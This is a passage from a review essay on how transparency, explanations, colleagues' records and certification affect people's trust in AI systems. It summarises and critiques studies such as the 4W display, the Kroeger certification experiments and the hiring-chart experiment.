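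The sellers wanted to know what their colleagues had done with Kuro's recommendations, so the first attempt at a fix was a shared spreadsheet pinned in their chat channel. Whenever Kuro gave a borderline recommendation, the seller entered the case number, whether they had accepted the price, and a tweet-length reason. Within a week the spreadsheet had more than 400 entries, and sellers had started voting for the comments they found useful. Engagement with Kuro rose from 10% to 42%. The company then built the 4W into Kuro, next to each recommendation, and engagement reached 87%.

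### What the two studies can show

The spreadsheet is the most persuasive part of the Kuro story. Most sellers had ignored Kuro's technical explanation, but sellers left their usual software hundreds of times in a week to fill in the spreadsheet, so they clearly wanted to know what their colleagues were doing.

SalesCorp had no control group, so it is harder to tell how much of the rise to 87% came from the display. It could have given the feature to a randomly chosen half of its sales teams and compared them with the rest. Some of the increase may have come from the workshops, from a year of attention to an expensive tool that was failing, or from staff having taken part in the design. The author who worked with SalesCorp also contributed to the intervention that the paper reports as a success.

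The problem is worse in the paper's other success story. Analysts at a cybersecurity company used Atlas, an AI system for managing firewalls, to find network ports that someone had forgotten to close. Only 2% of the workforce engaged with it. The analysts all knew that the company had fired a colleague, "Julie", for following a mistaken recommendation from Atlas. Engagement rose to 93% within a month after the company added the 4W. But the company had also changed its policies and training, and renegotiated its contract with the model's supplier to take some of the liability off the analysts. Those changes alone might have led analysts who were afraid of ending up like Julie to start using Atlas.

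The interview study had no control group either. The same people gave both prices with an interviewer present, and some might have changed their answer simply because the interviewer asked again. The researchers also wrote the examples, in which most teammates had rejected the AI's price and a director had sold at a loss, so the lower prices are unsurprising. If the screen had shown three colleagues who held firm at $100 and made the sale, the mean might well have stayed near $100. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues call their insights "formative instead of evaluative" and say that they did not design the study to measure the effect. Ehsan and Riedl are less careful when they write that the study "found" that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust.

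Even a randomised trial at SalesCorp would not have shown whether sellers trusted Kuro more or set better prices if it had measured only engagement. A seller who reads why three colleagues rejected Kuro's price and then rejects it too has presumably engaged with the system, though she may trust it less than before.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a different kind of display, an interface that sets out the claims and supporting evidence in a language model's answers to questions about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with a plain one, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on its answers. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance. Lower trust may also have had little effect on reliance because several participants were short of time and did little editing, whatever they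 thought of the model.

### Experiments on seeing what others think

Several controlled experiments have tested parts of the idea, though not the full 4W display. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked paid online workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answer, and some also saw another worker's answer. In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but more likely to reject it when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions.

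The problem was that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was correct, which can easily happen when the AI is usually correct. Suppose the AI is right about 80 reviews out of 100, and a colleague wrongly disagrees with it on 16 of those 80 but catches 12 of its 20 mistakes. A user would then see 28 disagreements, and the AI would be right in 16 of them, more than half. The same could happen to a seller who sees every time a colleague rejected Kuro's price.

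In a second experiment, with 516 people, the results were similar whether Lu and colleagues said that the second opinion came from a person or from another AI model, so its content seems to have mattered more than its source. In a third experiment, with 336 people, users could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its good advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is promising for displays that users open when they need them, although people who ask for a second opinion may differ from people who don't.

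These experiments differ considerably from the 4W. The other workers gave only their opinion of the film review, while Jess gave a reason for departing from the AI's price. A user can check a reason against the case in front of her, so it might be more useful than an opinion alone, but these experiments cannot show whether it is.

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, studied how it feels to go along with other people or against them. They asked 245 people in the UK to imagine a new employee at a consulting firm who sees that others usually consult an AI tool or, in another version, a senior analyst. The employee then chooses one of the two, and the client is unhappy with the resulting report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale. Where asking the analyst was normal, choosing the AI added about 1.1 points of regret compared with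 choosing the analyst. Where using the AI was normal, it added only about 0.6. Whether the employee had been watching colleagues or a superior made no significant difference.

Kornowicz and colleagues found that participants imagined less regret about using an AI when things went wrong if they had seen that others used it, even though they knew nothing about how good it was. The study measured imagined regret, not trust or reliance, but the result fits what a cybersecurity analyst told Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, that "you are safe" if at least one other person has done something similar with the AI. This gives an employee a good reason to want to see how others have used the system, but also a motive to copy a colleague who may be wrong. Kornowicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which people were more likely to adopt an algorithm after seeing others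 use it than after learning how accurate it was.

### Copying, surveillance and other risks

The participants in the interview study themselves saw the danger of copying other users. They worried about groupthink, and about people following someone senior or a friend. A human resources manager thought the consequences would be much more serious in hiring. Several participants also took Jess's discount as permission to offer one. They were probably right that the company would allow it, but that doesn't mean Scout Inc. needs a discount.

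Copying also makes the record misleading for later users. If a director rejects the AI's price, 20 sellers reject it because she did, and another 10 reject it for their own reasons, the summary reports 31 rejections, although only 11 people formed a judgement. People may also go along with a group without being convinced. In an experiment on moral choices, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found signs that a human majority's influence depended on the situation, while an AI's reasoning might change people's attitudes more deeply. If so, some of those 20 sellers might privately have thought the AI's price was fine.

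One partial remedy is to ask users for their own decision before showing them anyone else's. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues did this in their interviews, and a real tool could do the same and record both answers. Managers could then see how many of the rejections were independent.

Surveillance is harder to deal with because a manager who wants to find fault can use the same record that helps colleagues. One security analyst said the 4W would be extremely valuable for working out what went wrong after an attack, but warned that employees of organizations that love to surveil people would be "out of luck". Others asked who would see the information and what those people could do with it, and some feared that employers would force people to share it.

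Participants suggested showing job titles in place of names, or only totals for a whole group, and letting each team set its own rules. The Atlas analysts voted against showing names and chose years of experience instead, and engagement still reached 93%. That fits the low ranking of "who" in the interviews. But when names are hidden, a seller who wants to know more can't call the person who wrote the comment. In a team of five, a job title and a date may still be enough to identify someone. The employer can also still look up the names if the system stores them.

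A display of how colleagues have used the system can quickly become overcrowded. The mock-up showed three colleagues, while SalesCorp's spreadsheet collected more than 400 entries in a week. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues suggest summaries, filters, and letting users decide what counts as a similar case. But someone still has to choose what to show, and a company that wanted its staff to accept more of the AI's prices could show them three colleagues who had accepted and done well.

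The record also depends on people taking the time to contribute. One participant, a designer who worked with oncologists, said it was very hard to get them to give feedback to a system because they had so little time. Short entries, like those at SalesCorp, make this easier, and the Atlas analysts agreed on a standard template for giving reasons. But people may still prefer to write up the times they overruled the AI and were right. If they leave out the times they were wrong, overruling the AI will seem to work better than it does.

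Finally, old entries can mislead users after the developer updates the model. Jess's comment might persuade a seller to reject a price from a newer version that already accounts for the budget cuts. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues recommend flagging such differences wherever the display shows past decisions, and the Atlas analysts asked to see the date of the last data update next to each decision.

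## Telling users about the rules, safeguards and company behind a system

Unlike a seller at SalesCorp, who can look up what her colleagues did with Kuro's prices, the loan applicant has no colleagues who have dealt with the bank's model. A company can still tell people like her who has checked the system, which rules it follows and what happens to their data. Researchers call this a social explanation because it describes the institutions around a system rather than how it works.

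### The aeroplane argument

Most airline passengers can't explain how a plane works and have never met the pilot. *Social Explainability of AI*, by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, argues that they fly because they trust the regulators and certifiers who oversee planes and pilots. Patients trust certified surgeons to operate on them for the same reason. The argument draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens. For centuries, people relied on what they personally knew of someone before trusting them with anything dangerous, but now they mostly rely on institutions. AI might earn trust in the same way, without the public having to learn how a model works.

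Knowles and Richards (2021) take the argument further in *The Sanction of Authority*. They argue that members of the public can't assess AI systems one by one, because they encounter so many, often without noticing. People can instead trust or distrust, as a whole, the laws, auditors and penalties that determine which systems companies may use. On this view, people need to know that someone with the right skills can examine a system and has the authority to act on what they find. Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves.

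That last step seems too strong. An auditor who checks the model's overall accuracy probably won't notice a mistake in one applicant's file, but the applicant might if she can see what counted against her. Knowles and Richards do want people to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court. They think records of who approved a system, and why, would help more than a simplified account of how it works.

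The comparison with aviation is also limited because trust in flying may owe as much to a visible safety record as to certification. Passengers know that planes rarely crash, and they would hear about it if one did. Wrongly refused loans don't make the news, and the bank itself seldom learns that it made a mistake. Telling users about a regulator doesn't give them a safety record to judge by.

### Testing social explanations on online adverts

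Kroeger and colleagues began with four sessions in which 24 people discussed AI systems they knew, such as Alexa or face recognition, and wrote down what they wanted to know about them. Some questions were about how well the systems worked. Others were about what data a system collected, how well the company protected it, and who controlled and regulated AI.

The researchers used these answers to write explanations for three online adverts, for roofing, project management and electronics. There were four kinds:

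- **Technical:** The AI model chose the advert by weighing several features, such as the user's search history (20%) and offline activity (30%), and their combined score was high.
- **Certification:** "This ad generation AI has been certified by the Information Commissioner's Office", the UK's data protection regulator.
- **Integrity:** The company values the user's right to privacy and will therefore not pass on their data.
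- **Disclosure:** The user saw the advert because they had searched for, say, carpentry tools. The company will store this information for only 24 hours and use it for nothing else.

The disclosure explanations combined social information with a little technical information about the earlier search. One certification explanation and one integrity explanation also mentioned a search. In total, five of the nine non-technical explanations were "combined" and four were purely social.

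In the main study, 350 people in the UK saw either three of the non-technical explanations or the three technical ones, except for 40 who saw both sets. After each advert, they rated two statements from 0 to 5: that they were confident in the system, and that they liked using it for decision making. The trust score was the average of the two ratings.

The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on trust (p = 0.188), but it interacted strongly with digital literacy (p < 0.001). People who rated their digital skills as only "satisfactory" trusted the system least when they got a technical explanation, while those who rated their skills as "excellent" trusted it most when they got one. For those in between, the type of explanation made little difference. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an overall average.

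Combined explanations also produced more trust than purely social ones, even when both made the same claim about certification or privacy. Adding a single sentence about the user's earlier search therefore seems to have helped. Kroeger and colleagues suggest giving everyone the social information and letting users choose how much technical detail to add.

The result for less skilled users is less secure than the p-value suggests. Only 17.7% of the sample, about 62 people, put themselves in the lowest group, and only some of them saw a technical explanation. Participants rated their own skill, so the groups may differ in confidence as much as in knowledge. The technical explanation was longer than the others, and it disclosed that the company was using people's offline activity but included no promise to protect their data. Some participants may have understood it and disliked what they learned.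 A fairer test would include the same facts about data collection in every explanation.

The trust measure is also weak. A statement about liking a system for decision making doesn't suit an advert for roofing, and neither statement covers whether people would make themselves vulnerable to the system. The mean score was only 2.32 out of 5, and little was at stake. Someone who is indifferent to the word "certified" under an advert might care a good deal about it on a letter refusing them a loan.

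### When background information makes no difference

A preregistered experiment from the University of Siena found that background information had almost no effect on trust. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, randomly assigned 280 Italians to read one of three texts. The "human-centred" text described the history and development of AI, the technical text described what AI systems can do, and the control text was a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated AI systems in six imaginary situations, two each in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. In each area, one system made recommendations and the other generated content.

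Neither text about AI raised trust significantly above the level in the tiramisu group, and the overall effect of the text was not significant (p = 0.203). Trust depended far more on what the system was used for. People trusted AI most in insurance, somewhat less in medicine and least in personal relationships.

The human-centred text wasn't a social explanation. It described how AI had developed over the decades, but not who had checked the system participants were rating or what would happen if it went wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a short general text about AI does little for trust in a particular system than that social explanations do little. Participants also found the technical text harder to understand than the other two, which may have weakened any effect it had.

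### What people say they want from an AI company

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked about the company instead of the system. They showed 600 people in Singapore short descriptions (vignettes) of imaginary AI companies. The descriptions varied in five respects, with three levels of each, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them, and the researchers discarded each participant's first 13 grades as practice. A company with the worst level in all five respects would get a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much some of the better levels added.

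| The company... | Compared with a company that... | Added to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| fully explains how its AI works | explains nothing | 1.82 |
| explains selectively | explains nothing | 0.87 |
| considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | does neither | 1.52 |
| follows international standards | follows only its own | 0.62 |
| follows national standards | follows only its own | 0.47 |
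| makes AI that copes with many complex environments | makes AI that copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

Participants then chose between pairs of companies. When one company stood out for its full explanations and the other for considering society and listening to customers, 57.5% preferred the first.

Participants in the experiment never saw an explanation, though. They read only that a company provided one, and nothing suggested that an ordinary person could follow it. Prissé and colleagues think that participants may have expected others to evaluate the technology and tell them whether to trust it. If so, a company's willingness to explain matters even to people who won't read the explanation, which is close to the aeroplane argument. This would also help reconcile the result with Kroeger and colleagues' finding that technical explanations put off less skilled users, since the same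 person might like knowing that an explanation exists but dislike having to read it.

The small effect of performance doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether AI works, because even the worst company in the experiment made technology that could do its job in standard conditions. Prissé and colleagues also left out certification and government regulation, and did not vary whether anyone enforced the standards. Participants graded 40 companies in a row, knowing only five facts about each, so they probably paid more attention to those facts than a customer would.

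### Signalling and trust transfer

Signalling theory helps to explain why a company's willingness to be open might by itself influence people who can't judge its technology. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as starting from a situation in which one party knows more than the other. The bank, for example, knows how carefully it tested its model, but the applicant doesn't. A signal is something the better-informed party does that reveals what it is really like. Costly signals are more believable because a company with something to hide is less likely to send them.

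Suppose 50 out of 100 lenders score applicants fairly. If lenders can print "we treat you fairly" without expense or penalty, all 100 will print it, and an applicant who reads it still has a 50% chance of dealing with a fair lender. Now suppose an auditor tests all the models and certifies 45 of the fair lenders and 5 of the unfair ones. An applicant who sees a certificate then has a 90% chance (45 out of 50) of dealing with a fair lender. Applicants may find the printed statement as reassuring as the certificate, even though only the certificate helps them identify a fair lender.

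Trust transfer occurs when trust in one party leads people to trust another party they associate with it. Park and Yoon (2024), in *Beyond the code*, examined whether trust in an AI system transfers to the company that owns it. In an online experiment with 537 participants, signals that the algorithm was transparent made users more satisfied with their relationship with the parent company. The signals had this effect indirectly, through trust in the system and trust in the company, as one would expect if users first came to trust the system and then extended that trust to its owner.

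This kind of analysis, called mediation analysis, can't establish by itself whether trust in the software leads to trust in the company or the reverse. Both are plausible. Users who already like a company may trust its software for that reason, and Prissé and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who trusted a company were also more willing to adopt its AI services. Either way, users can come to trust a system or company that hasn't earned it. For example, an honest account of how a chatbot chooses its answers is a reason to trust the chatbot, but a poor reason to trust its parent company with one's medical records.

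### Reassurance that a system does not deserve

All this gives a company with a bad system a motive to reassure people. In the advertising experiment, the line about the Information Commissioner's Office would have had the same effect on participants whether or not it was true, because they could not check it. Kroeger and colleagues accept that winning trust for a system does not make it trustworthy. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they behave. Outsiders often lack the access needed to check these claims, and companies commonly justify this by citing trade secrets, privacy or security.

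The harm this does depends partly on whether such statements work, and the evidence from certification labels is mixed. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that even a simple label raised trust, and that one listing principles of trustworthy AI raised it further. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. That loss of trust would be reasonable if the unlabelled systems had failed an audit, but unfair to a small developer who couldn't afford one.

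Tausch and colleagues found that assurances of quality had almost no effect on trust in an automated financial adviser. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance through an online adviser. Some participants got an automated adviser with no information about its quality, while others got one with either a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and the amounts invested did not differ significantly either. Trust changed substantially when participants later learned whether the adviser had made or lost money.

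The wording may partly explain this, because the description of the certificate also said that it did *not* ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. Few companies would include such a warning. Who issues the certificate seems to matter too. In an earlier study, *In seal we trust* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This is sensible if the institution deserves its reputation, but otherwise the seal will mislead the people who trust the institution most.

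People may also misunderstand what a true statement covers. Tausch and colleagues cite research from the early days of online shopping on a seal that vouched for a website's business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. Similarly, a bank's customers could easily read a certificate for data protection as proof that the bank's credit scores are accurate.

A certificate might do the most harm by making people less careful. In *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification increased their trust and reduced their vigilance before they used the system, but both effects diminished after they had used it. A loan officer who handles hundreds of cases might similarly correct her first impression if she finds out when the model was wrong, but an applicant sees only one decision and cannot learn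 from repeated use.

### What would make a statement worth believing

The earlier example of the lenders suggests testing any reassuring statement by asking whether the company could still have made it if the system were bad. "We value your privacy" fails this test because any company can say it. A certificate passes only if the certifier would have refused to certify a bad system, which depends on what the certifier examined.

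Reading the company's documents may not be enough. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a complete trial in which researchers assessed a system that recognises emotions from faces. They used a catalogue of requirements from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and fixed the shortcomings they found. Testing the software revealed reliability problems that a review of the documentation alone could have missed. Auditors of the bank would therefore need to run the model on real cases as well as read the manual.

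A mathematical proof is the most demanding kind of check. Ordinary testing tries a limited number of cases, so a system can pass every test and still fail on the next customer. Formal verification translates both the system and a desired property into logic and determines whether the property holds for every possible input. Tausch and colleagues give the example of an investment adviser that must recommend a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse client:

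for every client *x*, if *x* is risk-averse, then the portfolio recommended to *x* is low-risk.

If the property fails, the software that checks it can produce an example of a client for whom the adviser breaks the rule. If it holds, no combination of answers, however unusual, will lead the adviser to break the rule. But the proof covers only that rule. It doesn't show that the portfolio will make money, or that "low-risk" means what the client thinks it means. Most clients can't follow the proof, so they still have to trust whoever checked it.

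There is less agreement on who should do the checking. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many people liked the idea of a central certifying body, while one suggested leaving the checking to users. Knowles and Richards favour expert auditors from outside the company, backed by regulators who can enforce the rules. They say the spread of companies certifying themselves damages public trust. They also want the authorities to announce when they have found a harmful system and stopped its use. That would help people judge the auditor, because someone who never hears of a system failing can't tell a strict auditor from one who certifies everybody.

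Certification also has to be updated as the system changes. If the bank's manager raises the cut-off or the supplier updates the model, last year's audit no longer describes the system in use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification that covers a system's whole life and works alongside regulation. Laws such as the EU AI Act set minimum requirements, technical standards spell them out in detail, and certifiers check whether a system meets them. The paper acknowledges that certification may not change companies' behaviour if buyers don't care about it.

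Another drawback of most seals is that they convey only positive information. Pfeuffer tested a label modelled on traffic lights, which could rate the trustworthiness of an imaginary smart fridge or voice assistant from low to high. Participants trusted products with higher ratings more and were willing to pay more for them. If the ratings were accurate, a label like this could lower trust in bad systems as well as raise it in good ones. But companies are unlikely to display low ratings on their own products unless the law requires it.

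## When more transparency raises trust, lowers it or leaves it unchanged

An honest explanation of a bad AI system should lower people's trust in it. On average, though, people trust more explainable systems more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. Many of those studies could still have found no effect or the opposite one, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

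### Four ways an explanation can affect trust

The bank might send the refused applicant a list of the features that counted most against her, which may reduce her uncertainty. If she feared the model was arbitrary, she learns that it used her income and her time in the job, which are sensible things for a lender to consider.

The list may also reveal an error, such as someone else's missed payments in her file, and she will then rightly trust the model less.

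A very long list may overload her. Yu, Li and Fan (2023), in *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity*, describe earlier research by Zhao and colleagues on advice-giving systems. Users who received more information found the system more transparent, but past a certain point, the more transparent they found it, the less they felt they understood it, and trust fell.

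Finally, the list may make the model look competent, whether or not it is, because it presents precise percentages in a neat chart. She may never compare the chart with her own file.

These effects are hard to tell apart when users cannfind out whether the system is right. Yu and colleagues asked 375 people in China to imagine a sales executive at a drinks company who works with an AI system that forecasts weekly sales. Some read that the system gave only its forecast, and others that it also gave information about how it had reached it. Average trust was 3.97 out of 7 in the first group and 5.48 in the second. The second group also saw more to gain from the system and less to fear from it. But nobody in the study made a forecast or saw one turn out right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the description removed a reasonable worry or just sounded good.

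A useful explanation helps a loan officer notice when the bank's model is wrong about an applicant, while a merely persuasive one makes her less likely to notice. When the model is right, both kinds lead her to accept its answer, and no harm follows. To tell them apart, an experiment has to include some wrong outputs and record what people do with them.

### Explaining a disappointing result

People who get the result they expected have little reason to study an explanation of it, while those who get a worse result will want to know why. Psychologists call this mismatch between expectation and result an expectation violation, and it may be why the same explanation affects some users and not others.

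Kizilcec (2016) took the idea for *How Much Information?* from a dispute over homework grades in a large class. Students noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when the instructor published the original grades next to the corrected ones.

Kizilcec tested this in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three versions of the results page. The first gave the grade in a single sentence, the second added a short description of how the algorithm corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy, and the third also showed each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had changed it. Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec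 counted them as disappointed if their own grade was more than two points above the one they received. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the page showed | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect on trust across all learners (p = 0.42), but the effect of disappointment depended on how much the page showed (p = 0.035). Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others when they saw only a grade, and about as much when they also read how the procedure worked. The gap returned once they saw the raw grades. To explain why reading about the procedure closed the gap, Kizilcec cites procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure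 was fair. The raw grades may have confused learners or turned their attention back to the outcome.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter, since each number in the table is based on an average of 17 people. The gap closed in the middle row because trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners than in the row above, and 0.48 points lower among the others, which could well be noise. The trust score was an average of four answers, including one about how well the learner understood the grading. A description of the procedure could raise that answer, and therefore the score, without making anyone more trusting. Kizilcec could not assign disappointment at random, so the disappointed learners may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being overconfident.

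A later experiment did control what people expected. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, built a fictitious dating site and had 227 people use it. All were single and lived in the United States, according to Penn State's news release *To explain or not?*. They answered questions about themselves and what they wanted in a partner, and the site displayed a message that it normally generated five "Top Picks" for each user. It then showed them two, five or ten, and pointed out any difference from the usual number. Each participant also received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none, which made nine groups of about 25 people.

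The paper and the news release agree about users who got fewer picks than promised, but not entirely about the others.

| Top Picks shown | The paper | The news release |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A detailed explanation raised trust | Users required a more detailed explanation |
| Five | A concise explanation worked better | Users trusted the site without an explanation |
| Ten | A detailed explanation raised trust | A simple explanation raised trust |

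The paper is more reliable where they differ. Either way, people wanted a reason even for an unexpectedly good result, which surprised the researchers. One of them, S. Shyam Sundar, suggests that someone who gets too many matches may worry that their criteria are too broad, while someone who gets too few may think something is wrong with them personally.

More detail helped disappointed daters but seems to have put off disappointed learners, possibly because they were given different kinds of detail. The dating site gave a longer account of its algorithm, whereas Kizilcec's fullest page added figures about the learner's own result, including any low grades. If that difference explains the results, a bank would reassure a refused applicant more by describing how it scores people than by sending her all her sub-scores.

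Neither experiment tested whether the reassurance was justified. Suppose two learners expected 9 points and got 5, one because her essay was weak and the other because her graders barely read it and the algorithm failed to correct for that. The paragraph about the procedure would reassure them equally. On the dating site, the researchers set how many picks each person saw, so the explanations cannot have raised trust by revealing where the number came from. A refused applicant who reads about a fair procedure may also be reassured and stop asking questions, even if her file contains someone else's missed payments.

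### How much detail is too much

Kizilcec took the results as early evidence that trust first rises with transparency and then falls. *Balancing AI transparency* (2025) also challenges the assumption that more transparency is always better. In an online experiment, 491 participants had two interactions with AI. Their intention to use it had a non-linear relationship with transparency, so equal increases in transparency did not always have the same effect.

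A relationship of this kind could produce contradictory findings even if each is correct for the explanations tested. Suppose average trust is 3 out of 7 with no explanation, 5 with a short one and 3 with a long one. A researcher who compares no explanation with the short one will find that transparency raises trust. One who compares the short one with the long one will find that it lowers trust, and one who compares no explanation with the long one will find no effect.

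But the idea is easy to overuse, since almost any set of mixed results will fit some curve. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare more than three lengths of explanation with similar content and predict beforehand where trust should peak. The peak will probably differ between people, given that Kroeger and colleagues found that a technical explanation had opposite effects on users with low and high digital skills. Intention to use a system is also different from trust.

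### Admitting to the use of AI

Transparency can also concern a person's use of AI rather than the system itself, as when a consultant tells a client that a chatbot drafted the report. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined how such disclosure affects trust in the person, using 13 studies that covered tasks from communications to art and people from supervisors to professors. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

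The trade publication Verdict reports a similar experience at the *Financial Times*, where disclaimers about AI put off some readers.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI is a legitimate way to do the work. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), supports this. In one of its experiments, people who learned that someone had used AI trusted that person less. They also thought the person was less committed, the work was less typical of how such work is done, and the result was less authentic.

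People who want to keep others' trust therefore have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. But Schilke and Reimann, of the University of Arizona, found that trust falls further when someone else reveals it than when people admit it themselves. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers a client's trust in a consultant by one point, and being caught lowers it by two. If the chance of being caught is 30%, staying silent lowers trust by an average of 0.6 points, so silence is better for her reputation, but honesty becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 50%. Schilke and Reimann write that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

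Whether the client *should* trust her less depends on what he is trusting her for. If he is paying for a correct report, and the chatbot's draft is as accurate as her own would have been, she deserved to keep the trust she lost by being honest. But her honesty has given him a good reason to trust her less if he is paying for her judgement and she barely read the draft.

The amount of detail seems to matter here too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure about AI, a single line or a detailed statement. Readers checked the articles' sources more often with either kind of disclosure, but trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed statement. With only 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the single line. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes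 a field experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, in which detailed disclosure likewise reduced engagement and, in conversational settings, slightly reduced trust.

### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

An experiment on hiring provides the most direct evidence on whether explanations expose faults or hide them. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. The score was accurate for three applicants, judging by ratings from six graduate students in organisational psychology, and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as English skills and final grade, raised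 or lowered the score.

The charts for the wrong scores contained mistakes that anyone could find by checking the CV. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and her English as strong points against her, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to notice the mismatch and move further from the score.

Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. Participants still noticed the errors to some extent, since their ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points and from the accurate ones by 15.

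They did so without increasing reported trust. Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), but said they trusted it about as much as the others did. Measuring trust only with a questionnaire would have made the charts seem harmless.

After each applicant, participants also said whether the score was what they had expected. Wrong scores surprised them more, and this surprise statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, but for only 5.3 points of the 12.3-point difference in how far people moved from the scores. Hunsicker and colleagues think that anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little, also played a part. The charts were meant to make wrong scores more surprising, but they did not.

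Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a chart full of mistakes may convince people because they take the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy, or because they settle for the feeling of having understood. They cite earlier research in which people trusted inaccurate systems even when the explanations were nonsensical. A simpler reason may also be that the charts repeated the scores' mistakes, so a participant who glanced at both saw two pieces of evidence that appeared to agree.

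There are reasons to be cautious about the main finding. Hunsicker and colleagues had not planned the analysis that produced it, although they had written in advance that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. They tested only one kind of chart, and every error was large and in the same direction. They collected the data in 2022, and people who have since used chatbots every day may treat AI explanations differently. Still, they assigned the charts at random and measured what people did, so their experiment is better evidence than most.

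Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how an explanation could mislead people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation of the AI's answer. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with some of its input data until it was right only half the time. They gave participants no feedback on their performance.

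On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a "positive consultation") 0.6 times and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a "negative consultation") 1.0 times, so they ended up with about 0.4 fewer correct answers than they had started with.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and Matschak and colleagues calculated how this impression was related to negative consultations. Their statistical model has three paths. Directly, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer negative consultations (−0.255). But they also thought the AI more competent (0.796), and people who thought so made more of them (0.265). And they held the AI more responsible for the outcome (0.664), which again went with more of them (0.327). Multiplying along each path and adding up gives the total:

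−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

The two harmful paths add up to 0.428, which outweighs the helpful one. The path through responsibility makes sense, because someone who thinks the AI is responsible for the answer has less reason to check it. People who found the AI more transparent also made more *positive* consultations, by almost the same amount (0.174). So they followed the AI more in general but didn't get better at judging when to follow it.

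The result is weaker than the numbers make it look, because it comes from another mediation analysis, which can't establish cause by itself. For instance, participants answered the questions after finishing the tasks, so those who had just followed the AI may have called it competent to justify themselves. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making negative consultations was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The experiment shows a plausible way for explanations to do harm, but the hiring experiment is better evidence that they can.

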